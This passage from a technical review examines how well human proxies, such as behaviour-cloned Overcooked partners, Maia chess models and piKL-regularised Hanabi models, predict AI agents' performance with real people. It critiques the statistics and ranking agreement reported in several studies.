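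For the three methods without human data, tests with the clone led to the same conclusion as tests with people. With the clone, GAMMA did as well or better in every kitchen, and with people it scored higher in all six comparisons, although the difference for MEP in Counter Circuit may be due to chance ($p=.64$).

The result was different for agents trained on human data. When paired with the held-out clone, GAMMA-HA had no large advantage over a best response to a clone in either kitchen. When paired with people in Counter Circuit, GAMMA-HA scored 91.1 and the best response scored 53.5. Results with the clone were closer to results with people in Multi-strategy Counter, where the two agents' scores with people did not differ significantly ($p=.43$).

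The warning can be put in terms of errors. Let $e(\pi)$ be the amount by which the test clone $\hat h$ overrates agent $\pi$, so that $J(\pi,\hat h) = V(\pi) + e(\pi)$. The clone puts agents $A$ and $B$ in the wrong order if $A$ is better with people and

$$e(B)-e(A) > V(A)-V(B).$$

A best response to a clone $b$ is the policy that scores highest with $b$, whether its points come from good teamwork or from $b$'s mistakes. If $\hat h$ makes the same mistakes, training with $b$ also raises $e$. An agent that never trained with a clone doesn't get this increase. For the two agents to score about the same with $\hat h$ in Counter Circuit, the difference in error had to be about as large as the difference in their scores with people, which was 37.6 points on the scale of the 60-second games.

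Exploitation is a plausible reason for the mismatch, but Liang and colleagues did not isolate it from other causes. The clones may instead have lacked some behaviors that people show. One participant complained that the best response to a clone "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". In Counter Circuit, good pairs pass onions across the counter, and an agent whose training partner rarely did this would have had little chance to learn it. Another participant noticed that a GAMMA agent had started putting onions on the counter after they did. An agent trained with a memoryless clone gains nothing from picking up its partner's habits during a game, because the clone has no lasting habits.

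Liang and colleagues also tested the agents with held-out self-play partners, and GAMMA-HA did better than the best response to a clone, as it did with people. This result is weaker support than it seems because GAMMA-HA learned from a model of AI agents, so a test with other AI agents may favour it, just as a test with a clone favours an agent trained with one.

Noise in the human scores is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The published p-values overstate the certainty. Some are as small as $10^{-113}$, which is impossible with 80 people unless the test counted each person's play as many separate observations. An earlier round of human scores, which the paper keeps in an appendix as outdated, is better evidence. Six kinds of agent appear in both rounds, which gives 15 pairs in each of the two kitchens, and 28 of the 30 pairs have the same order in both rounds. If the two rounds used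 different people, rankings with people are quite repeatable in these kitchens, at least for differences this large.

Rankings also change from one study to another. Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021, and Liang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that an agent trained without human data can beat a best response to a clone. In Liang and colleagues' 2024 study, however, Fictitious Co-Play scored less than half as much with people as the best response to a clone did in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues also overstate GAMMA-HA's results in their summary, where they claim leads of 60% and 43% over the most competitive baselines. By the scores in the table, the leads are 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the best response to a clone in Multi-strategy Counter.

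People also rated the agents, which clones can't do. In Multi-strategy Counter, they rated the agent trained with GAMMA's model of human games above the best response to a clone, although the GAMMA agent scored lower. A patient partner can make up for a bad agent by doing most of the cooking, in which case the score doesn't reflect how annoying the agent was.

### Five games behind a test partner

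*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) introduced Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which trains a population of self-play agents on thousands of randomly generated kitchens and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of training. To build their proxies, they split the 2019 human games for each kitchen into two sets, with about 70% in one and the rest in the other, and fitted the test clone to the smaller set, which held at most five games.

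Each game has two players, so a test clone learned from at most ten people, or at most six in Forced Coordination, which had only three test games. Five games of 1,200 timesteps contain 12,000 recorded actions. If 58% of those are "do nothing", the clone had about 5,000 other actions to learn from.

With so few games, chance has a large influence on which habits the clone learns. Suppose half of all pairs go clockwise around Coordination Ring and half go anticlockwise. Both players have to go the same way, so five games give only five independent examples. The probability that at least four of the five pairs go in the same direction is

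$$\frac{2\,(5+1)}{2^5} = \frac{3}{8}.$$

In more than a third of such samples, the clone would learn a strong preference that people as a whole do not have. An agent that happened to prefer the same direction would score better than it deserved. With three games, the chance that all the pairs agree is one in four.

The researchers also recruited 73 people and randomly assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six kinds of agent. CECP had the highest average score with people, as it did with the clones across all five kitchens. None of the agents in this comparison had trained with a clone, so none had the advantage that Liang and colleagues warn about. The agreement between clones and people is encouraging, but it is only about which agent came first, and the two averages cover different sets of kitchens.

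The study also shows that varied training partners do not guarantee a good agent. The researchers measured how much the actions of each method's partner population differed in the same situations. CoMeDi's population was the most varied, at 0.43, and CECP's was the least, at 0.30, yet the CECP agent did better with people. This may be because it trained in many kitchens, whereas CoMeDi's agents trained separately in each kitchen.

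### Held-out artificial partners

Some studies test agents with artificial partners they did not train with, as Bard and colleagues proposed for Hanabi. These partners were made without human data, so a good score with them is evidence of flexibility but is not enough to conclude that the agent will do well with people.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with ZSC-Eval, a set of evaluation tools. They trained partners with extra rewards for particular jobs so that each would have its own preferences, and found that these partners varied in ways closer to human teams than other populations did. This finding about the partners' behavior supports using them in tests, but does not establish that those tests rank agents correctly.

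Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, used 12 partners of this kind to test an agent called TALENTS. The agent sorts the playing styles seen in training into clusters. During a game, it keeps checking which cluster best predicts its partner's moves and adjusts its play to match. The kitchens are busier than the standard ones, with two recipes, orders that expire and food that burns. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the same method, notes that the training data could also have come from human games, but the researchers deliberately used none.

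TALENTS averaged 431 points with the held-out partners across four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA and 195 for a best response to the training population. The order was reversed in Forced Coordination, where the best response scored 70, GAMMA 41 and TALENTS 28. Li and colleagues then collected data from 119 people, each of whom played a four-minute round with every agent in one of three kitchens. They slowed the agents down to the speed of an average player. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents, $F(2,166)=5.76$. The second number in brackets should be $2(N-3)$ for a design with three agents and three groups of people, which implies that 86 people were left after the researchers removed inactive and inattentive players.

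The same agent was therefore best overall with both the artificial partners and the people. One of the three kitchens in the human test was Forced Coordination, but the published human scores combine all three, so it is unclear whether the agents' order also reversed with people there.

The choice of artificial test partners can determine which agent scores highest. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) compared three ways of generating training partners that cooperate badly with one another. Two were LIPO, an older method, and CoMeDi. The third was their own XPM-WM, which saves time by training partners inside a learned simulation of the game. They trained an agent with each population and tested it with new partners from all three. The LIPO-trained agent served more dishes per game than the XPM-WM-trained agent with LIPO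 partners (5.66 against 4.88), but fewer with XPM-WM partners (4.88 against 6.62). Averaged over all the partners, the XPM-WM-trained agent served 5.80 dishes, the LIPO-trained agent 5.66 and the CoMeDi-trained agent 5.11, but that order depends on giving the three groups of partners equal weight.

Loo and colleagues then had 40 people from a local university play 20 games each, for a total of 800 games, or about 53 for each combination of the three agents and five kitchens. The agents got similar scores, which the researchers considered consistent with the results from artificial partners. This agreement is weak evidence that the artificial partners can stand in for people, because any set of partners that produced small differences between the agents would also have matched.

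Loo and colleagues' analysis of their participants' habits is more informative. They picked out people who put soup on plates unusually often or unusually rarely. The LIPO-trained agent served 1.76 more dishes than its average with the frequent platers and 1.17 fewer with the infrequent ones, a difference of almost three dishes, or nearly 60 points by the usual scoring. They conclude that their own agent varied least across all the habits they examined. Their figures support this for plating and movement, but for picking up onions their agent varied the most of the three agents.

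### Ranking agreement

The table lists these results alongside the 2019 comparison. "Clone" means a human proxy fitted to game logs, and "artificial" means a held-out partner built without human data.

| Study | Test partner | Agents compared | Result with the test partner | People | Result with people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone | Self-play, population training, best response to a clone | Best response to a clone first | 60 | First in three kitchens, about level with the best in two | Mostly, on first place |
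| Liang and colleagues | Clone | Three methods without human data, each with and without GAMMA | GAMMA level or better | 80 | GAMMA higher in all six comparisons | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Clone | GAMMA-HA, best response to a clone | No great difference | 80 | GAMMA-HA far ahead in one kitchen, slightly ahead in the other | No in Counter Circuit |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | Clone | CECP and five others with people | CECP first | 73 | CECP first | Yes, on first place |
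| Li and colleagues | Artificial | TALENTS, GAMMA, best response to a population | TALENTS first | 119 before filtering | TALENTS first | Yes, on first place |
| Loo and colleagues | Artificial | Agents trained with XPM-WM, LIPO and CoMeDi partners | XPM-WM slightly ahead | 40 | Similar scores | No clear order to compare |

A small-data clone seems to be a reasonable guide to large differences between agents that have not trained with clones, but it is not a safe way to compare those agents with ones that have. Even the first conclusion is less secure than it appears from the table, because the researchers in every row were testing their own method. They could use scores with test partners to decide which version to try with people, and a method that then failed with people would have been harder to publish. Studies in which the new method comes first on both measures are therefore more likely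 to appear than studies in which the measures disagree.

This selection would have less effect on the order of the other agents. Neither of the two later studies with clones calculates how well the full rankings match, although both tested enough agents to do so.

Researchers might be able to train better clones without recruiting more people, by using the games from the 2026 study. Its 73 participants each played six games of 200 timesteps, which comes to 87,600 human actions in two kitchens, or about 44,000 per kitchen. The test clones for those kitchens were trained on about 12,000. The study's games also come from about 36 people per kitchen, while the clones' training data came from ten at most. In these games, people played with AI agents, which is the situation a proxy is supposed to reproduce.

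## Chess models that separate players by rating and by identity

The Overcooked clones learned from pooled games, and their inputs did not identify the player. Online chess logs are much richer. Lichess, a free chess site, had hosted more than a billion games by 2020, and it stores both players' account names and ratings with each game. A rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Researchers have used the ratings to model players of a given skill, and the account names to model individuals.

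### One network for each level of skill

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned by behavioural cloning from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands range from 1100 to 1199 for Maia 1100 up to 1900 to 1999 for Maia 1900.

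The networks' design comes from Leela, an open-source engine that learned chess through self-play. Leela normally searches through possible continuations before it moves. Maia takes the position and the last six moves by each player, and outputs a probability for every move without searching. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and removing the earlier moves lowered it by about 3.

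The test used 10,000 new games from each band. The researchers left out each player's first five moves, which many people know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most probable move was the move the person played.

| Network | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
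| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players in or near the rating band it was trained on, and its accuracy fell as players' ratings moved further from that band. Maia 1900 matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

Stockfish, a conventional engine, showed no such pattern when weakened. It matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead the researchers let it look, and its strongest versions best predicted players at almost every level, including weak ones. Limiting an engine's search can therefore make it lose as often as a beginner without making it play like one. This is a reason to distrust any proxy chosen for its score, including Carroll and colleagues' H_Proxy.

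A rating band still pools thousands of people, and move accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the variety in their play a network keeps. Suppose 60% of players castle in some position and 40% push a pawn. A model that castles with probability 0.6 and one that always castles have the same accuracy, but the second never pushes the pawn. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for this reason. Cross-entropy loss distinguishes the two models, since the second has an infinite loss if anyone pushes the pawn.

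### Models of single players

To model individuals, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, took Maia 1900 and continued its training on one person's games, a step called fine-tuning. They did this separately for 400 players. On average, the personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the Maia network closest to that player's rating. The gain depended on having a great many games:

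| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The researchers then tried to identify players from their moves. They took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all the personal models on them, and named the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. This was right 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Habits in the opening helped a lot, since accuracy fell to 55% when the method used only the moves after each player's fifteenth.

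A small advantage on each move is enough to identify someone. Suppose that the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and another model predicts 50%. A hundred games contain about 4,000 usable moves, so the right model makes 200 more correct predictions on average. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is only

$$\sqrt{4000\,(0.55\cdot 0.45+0.5\cdot 0.5)}\approx 45.$$

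A model can therefore identify its player almost every time and still fail to predict nearly half of that player's moves. Accurate identification is good evidence that personal style exists and that the model has learned some of it, but weak evidence that the model could imitate that player convincingly.

Identification accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%, when it was based only on blunders, defined as moves that lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. A simpler classifier that used only the size of each move's effect on winning chances was right at most 1.4% of the time. Players differ much more in which mistakes they make than in how large those mistakes are. This supports Laidlaw and Dragan's point that human errors are not random noise.

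### One model for all ratings, and fewer games per person

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. The network receives the position and the rating bands of the player and the opponent. Each band has an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and the two players' embeddings change how much weight the network gives to different features of the board. Since all levels share one network, training on games from one band can improve its predictions for another.

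Maia-2 matched 53.3% of players' moves, averaged over three broad skill groups. The paper reports a lead of almost 2 points over a single Maia network applied to all three groups, but taking the best published Maia result for each group gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces the lead to about 0.8 points.

The larger improvement was in consistency. Stronger players should usually be more likely to find the right move. In 27% of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave to the right move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the separate networks. A tester using Maia-2 as a proxy could therefore change the partner's skill with less risk of also changing its habits at random.

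Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. This adaptation to the opponent is limited because the rating is fixed before the game starts. Maia-2 receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it cannot respond to how the opponent has been playing.

Personal models remained out of reach for most people, since fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to about 20 games with a method called Maia4All, which has three steps:

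1. Fine-tune Maia-2 on "prototype" players, who have long records and come from every level of skill, and give each of them a personal embedding.
2. Use a second network to find the prototypes whose play most resembles the new player's 20 games, and average their embeddings, with more weight on the closest matches.
3. Adjust this average to predict the new player's moves better, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

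With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% for Maia-2 to 53.2%. Fine-tuning Maia-2's rating embedding directly on the same games reached only 51.9%, so the prototypes mattered. They require players with long records under stable names, so the method can't work with logs that lack player identifiers, such as those available for Hanabi. A style that no prototype shares is probably hard to learn from 20 games.

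*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the previous best model, Allie, matched 55.9%. Maia-3 receives the current position and the seven before it. Including the earlier positions raised accuracy substantially, but going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. Recent moves evidently reveal something about a player's plans. The result gives no sign that the model learns an opponent's habits over a whole game, though average accuracy could easily miss an effect that matters in only a few positions.

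### Whether two personal models play as the two people did

People may play differently against different opponents, so two accurate personal models could still produce unrealistic games together. Hanna (*Amadeus*, 2026) tested this with models of eight leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, trained only on their games against players outside the group. Hanna then had each pair of models play 10,000 games and compared these with 1,609 real games between the same grandmasters.

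The comparison used total variation distance,

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 when two sets of games have the same mix of outcomes $x$ and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. Hanna calculated it once for wins, draws and losses and once for the families of openings played.

Hanna built the personal models in two ways. One replaced the player's rating with a personal embedding as input to the network, and the other re-ranked the network's five most likely moves to suit the player. Both passed a test of individual fidelity, in which all eight players' recorded moves were given a higher probability by the player's own model than by any of the other seven.

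However, the two methods reproduced different parts of the real encounters. Compared with a general model of elite players, personal embeddings reduced the distance for results from 0.164 to 0.150, but the distance for openings only from 0.554 to 0.537. Re-ranking reduced the distance for openings from 0.555 to 0.437, but left the distance for results at 0.163. If Hanna had tested only move prediction, both methods would have looked successful, even though each left one of these two features almost unchanged.

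Some of the remaining distance comes from small samples, since each pair had only 25 to 131 real games. With samples of that size, even perfect re-ranked models would have had a distance of about 0.32 for openings. The models also could not resign or agree to a draw, which affects the results of real games. Hanna could not determine how much of the rest came from imperfect models and how much from the way particular players respond to each other.

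### Chess with a weaker partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used two team versions of chess to test whether strong engines can work with weak ones. In both, a strong engine and a Maia network play one side together against a team of Leela and Maia. Most tests used Maia 1100, which imitates players near the 20th percentile on Lichess.

In tag-team chess, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult. A strong engine therefore has to avoid positions that only another strong engine could handle. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong engine is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia, the "hand", then chooses a move with a piece of that type. People also play this version, and Nakamura has said he often picks a less than optimal move that suits a weaker hand.

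Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent to compete with Leela as the strong partner:

- The Tree agent searches ahead using Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it concentrates on continuations that Maia considers natural.
- The Expector agent has models of the other players and uses Leela to evaluate positions. In tag-team chess it considers the four equally likely ways that the next two coin flips can fall, and picks the move with the best average winning chances. In hand-and-brain chess it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
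- The Attuned agent is a copy of Leela fine-tuned on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Their scores against the Leela team count a win as 1 and a draw as a half, so 50% means the teams are level. The last column gives scores in ordinary chess, where the tag-team version of each agent played Leela one-on-one.

| Agent partnered with Maia 1100 | Tag-team | Hand-and-brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
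|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both team games, although they were far weaker at ordinary chess. They did better because they took account of the weak players on the board. Their weakness alone does not explain the result, since Maia did badly as the strong partner.

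However, one of those weak players was on the opposing team. Hamade and colleagues tested a version of the Expector that only tried to set traps for the opposing Maia, and it scored 62.5% in tag-team chess, compared with 57.0% for a version that only tried to help its own Maia. In hand-and-brain chess, the Tree agent scored best even though its choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average. Much of its advantage came from mistakes by the opposing team. Overcooked and Hanabi have no opponents to exploit, so these scores overstate how well the agents would do in a purely cooperative game.

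The agents also had an advantage like that of Carroll and colleagues' gold standard, because they met the same Maia network they had been built around. With other partners in tag-team chess, the agents built for Maia 1100 did less well:

| Agent built for Maia 1100 | With Maia 1100 | With Maia 1900 | With weakened Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 41.5% | – |
| Expector | 66.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
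| Attuned | 55.0% | 51.5% | 44.0% |

The last column is the most important for choosing a proxy. Hamade and colleagues had matched this Stockfish to Maia 1100 in strength, but the Expector and Attuned agents went from beating the Leela team to losing to it. A test partner with the right skill but the wrong style can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents.

Differences between individuals had a smaller effect. Hamade and colleagues paired the Expector with 23 models fine-tuned to individual Lichess players, while the Expector used the general Maia network closest to each player's rating. The Expector's median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23 models. For two other players, they gave the Expector the exact personal model, and its scores rose from 57% to 68% with one and from 53% to 66.5% with the other. A model based on rating is therefore enough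 for a small advantage over Leela, and knowing a player's personal style adds considerably more. That added gain would be smaller with a real person, because nobody has an exact model of a person.

### What Maia leaves out as a partner

Maia learned from games in which one person made all of a side's moves. In tag-team chess, it still chooses each move as a lone player would. A person who knew that a much stronger partner might move next could play differently, for example by keeping the position simple or trying to continue the partner's plan.

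The omission is clearest in hand-and-brain chess. If $\pi(m)$ is Maia's usual probability for move $m$, and the brain names a piece type with the set of legal moves $M$, the hand plays $m$ with probability

$$\pi(m \mid M)=\frac{\pi(m)}{\sum_{m'\in M}\pi(m')}.$$

Suppose Maia's usual probabilities for three knight moves are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. After the brain names the knight, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third move is still only one-sixth as likely as the first, even if it is the only one that explains why the brain chose the knight. A person could reason that a strong partner must have had a particular knight move in mind and look for it, much as Hanabi players do with a hint. Maia could match human moves in ordinary games perfectly and still lack this ability, because the log contains no partners whose choices need interpreting.

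Hamade and colleagues used Maia rather than people in both games and left tests with people for future work. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, also used Maia in place of people to simulate "centaur" teams, in which a person and an engine choose moves together. Leela was the engine, and a third program chose between Maia's and Leela's moves when they disagreed.

Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether Maia stayed humanlike in the unfamiliar positions that such a team reaches. In 10,000 positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, Maia preferred captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, which fits known human tendencies. It was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards, although people tend to overlook such moves. Because they compared Maia only with Leela, the results do not establish how closely Maia's choices resemble those people would make in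 the same positions.

Tang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which people played against Maia. They randomly assigned Lichess players who challenged their bots to either Maia or Maia-2, and 40.3% of those who faced Maia and 41.2% of those who faced Maia-2 asked for a rematch. A similar experiment could make a person the teammate, playing the hand with Leela as the brain in some games and the Expector in others. This would test whether the Expector's lead depends on having Maia as its partner.

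## The 2022 Hanabi model of players of different skill

Maia's nine networks depended on the ratings Lichess stores with every game. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) modelled Hanabi players of different skill without ratings. They trained one clone on everyone's games, then created stronger players by mixing the clone's choices with a search program's in varying proportions. They trained an agent with these partners and tested it with people.

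### A clone of 235,000 games

Hu and colleagues obtained all the two-player games that people had played on the board game website BoardGameArena in a certain period, about 240,000 in total. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they filtered nothing out, so the data included games by beginners and by teams that lost all their lives. The average score was 15.88. They trained the clone on about 235,000 games and tested it on 4,000 others, where it matched 63.63% of the recorded moves.

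Most players in such a population have middling skill. A clone of all of them tends to play at a middling level too, and an agent that trains with it never learns how to respond to a strong partner. A clone can also play worse than the people it copies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that Maia 1900 was rated hundreds of points below the players it copied. The weakest Maia networks, however, played better than the players they copied, probably because averaging over many people removes individual mistakes.

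In Hanabi, the clone's score depends on how it chooses its moves. When it picks moves at random according to its own probabilities, it averages only 8.81 points with a copy of itself. A "greedy" clone, which always takes the most probable move, averages 19.72, more than the people in the logs. Random choice scores so much lower because every turn carries a small chance of a very unusual move, and three misplayed cards reduce the score to zero. But the greedy clone loses variety because it never makes the less common choice. Hu and colleagues used the greedy clone, so their problem was mainly that it played worse than a good player, rather than worse than the average one.

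### The piKL rule

The remedy came from Jacob and colleagues, who let a clone look ahead but penalised it for departing from human play. Let $\pi_h(a)$ be the probability that the clone gives to move $a$, and $Q(a)$ the score the team can expect after it. Their method, piKL, chooses moves with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\pi_h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_h(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

This is the policy that maximises

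$$\sum_a P(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{\pi_h(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when $P$ equals the clone's policy and grows as $P$ favours moves to which the clone gives low probability. Subtracting it as a penalty is one form of KL regularisation. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing, so $Q(a)-\lambda\log\big(P(a)/\pi_h(a)\big)$ must be the same for every move. Solving for $P(a)$ gives the rule.

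A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to the clone, and a small one lets expected score dominate. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Move | Clone's probability | Expected score | Probability at λ = 10 | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the oldest card | 0.60 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Hint "red" | 0.35 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Hint "4" | 0.05 | 21 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

At $\lambda=1$, the weight on hinting "red" is $0.35\,e^{20}$ and the weight on discarding is $0.60\,e^{18}$, so the hint is 4.3 times as likely. Hinting "4" is worth one point more than hinting "red", but it is still less likely because its starting probability is so low. A greedy player using this rule would discard when $\lambda$ is above 3.7, hint "red" when it is between 0.51 and 3.7, and hint "4" when it is below 0.51.

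The values $Q(a)$ come from search. A second network predicts which cards the player might be holding. The program deals a hand from those predictions, tries a move, and plays the game to the end with the clone choosing both players' moves. Hu and colleagues ran 10,000 of these simulations per turn, divided equally among the legal moves.

Jacob and colleagues had already tried the rule on BoardGameArena games. The scores here are for two greedy players who both search:

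| λ | Moves predicted, all games | Moves predicted, games scoring 20 or more | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 63.63% | 67.39% | 19.72 |
| 10 | 63.68% | 67.54% | 21.98 |
| 5 | 63.50% | 67.48% | 22.36 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 66.81% | 22.93 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 65.21% | 23.39 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 61.86% | 23.72 |
| 0 (search alone) | 25.30% | 28.87% | 19.98 |

At $\lambda=10$, search raised the score by more than two points without making action prediction less accurate. At $\lambda=0$, the score fell again, probably because each player's search assumes that its partner plays like the clone, which neither player did.

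A model that plays better does not necessarily play more like skilled people, though. In chess and Go, there is good evidence that search helps to model skilled players. With suitable settings, Jacob and colleagues raised Maia's accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% on players rated 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% on players rated 1100. Maia's creators had earlier found that search lowered accuracy, but their settings let it depart further from the clone. *Matilda* (2026) reports the same pattern in Go, where search added nothing for amateurs and about two percentage points for professionals. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the Allie model could not match players rated above 2000 without search.

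The Hanabi results give much less support. If a low $\lambda$ imitated good players, it should predict their moves better than the clone does. But in games that scored 20 or more, $\lambda=1$ was 2.2 points less accurate than the clone, compared with 3.4 points over all games. The gap is smaller in the high-scoring games, as expected, but search does not clearly beat the clone at any level of $\lambda$. High scores also depend on the deck and the partner, so these games are only a rough sample of skilled play.

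### Turning searched games into a human model

A game in which both players searched took about five minutes on one graphics processor, far too long for training an agent over millions of turns. Hu and colleagues therefore ran the search once and trained a new network to imitate the results, which is called distillation. They generated 250,000 games, which took 500 processors 42 hours. For each player in each game, they drew a $\lambda$ from one of four bell curves centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. The new network received the centre of the curve as an extra input, so they could later adjust its strength by changing that input.

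One round was enough in Hanabi, but the procedure can be repeated, with the new network playing out the games in the next round of search. Every round uses the original clone in the piKL rule to keep the model from drifting away from human conventions.

When playing with itself, the resulting model averaged 21.81 points at $\lambda=10$ and 22.66 at $\lambda=1$. Hu and colleagues had wanted a range from average players to exceptional ones, but these scores differ by less than a point, and even the lower one is almost six points above the average of the people in the logs. The model's greedy play is probably the main reason. When Jacob and colleagues let both searching players choose at random according to the rule, scores ranged from 15.23 at $\lambda=10$ to 22.60 at $\lambda=1$. Random choice would have produced weaker partners, but partly through slips that no beginner makes consistently.

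### A best response that keeps to human habits

Hu and colleagues next trained an agent as a best response to this model, with a new $\lambda$ for the partner in every game. An ordinary best response learns to take the move with the highest $Q(a)$. Theirs took the move with the highest

$$Q(a) + 0.1\,\log \pi_h(a),$$

which is the greedy piKL rule with $\lambda=0.1$. Under this rule, a move that people make 1% of the time has to be worth 0.39 points more than one they make half the time. The penalty is small enough to leave large gains alone, but it discourages strange moves that happen to get slightly better replies from one particular network.

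For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary best response to the original clone. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, while the clone averaged only 19.72 with itself. They suspected that the best response had learned to exploit the clone's quirks. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this, because a very good player can also raise a weak partner's score without exploiting its quirks.

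Hu and colleagues' own agent also searched during play, with 5,000 playouts per turn and $\lambda=2$, and the best response replaced the clone in the rule. At this setting, a one-point difference in expected score changes the relative weight of two moves by a factor of 1.6, and a 15-point difference by a factor of about 1,800. Search therefore seldom changes the trained agent's move except to prevent a disaster, such as losing the last life in a position unlike any seen in training. The playouts simulated the partner's moves with a version of the human model that lacked the $\lambda$ input, so the agent did not have to estimate its partner's skill. They named the complete agent piKL3, after its three uses of the rule.

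### Single games with 56 players

For the first human experiment, they recruited 56 people through board game forums, social media and Hanabi chat groups. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Hu and colleagues turned off chat, gave everyone random usernames, and made the AI agents wait longer before uncertain moves so that their timing would not give them away. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero. The table gives average scores with standard errors, grouped by how the players rated their own skill:

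| Players | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

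Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. Its lead of 2.64 points is plausible but uncertain. If the two averages are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.64 points about one time in six. Both agents did much better than the experts with beginners and intermediate players, where a clone of ordinary BoardGameArena players should help most.

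The experiment did not show a clear difference between the two agents. Over all 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total than the ordinary best response, and 20 of those came from a single game with a newcomer.

### Repeated games with experts

The second experiment was meant to find a difference between the two agents. Experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the agents, and knew which one they were playing with. They earned $0.60 for every point. The ordinary best response averaged 21.21 ± 0.59 points over 111 games, and piKL3 averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 over 113. Teams scored a perfect 25 points in 25 games with the ordinary best response and in 36 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues do not give the number of experts, but the 20-game limit implies at least 12.

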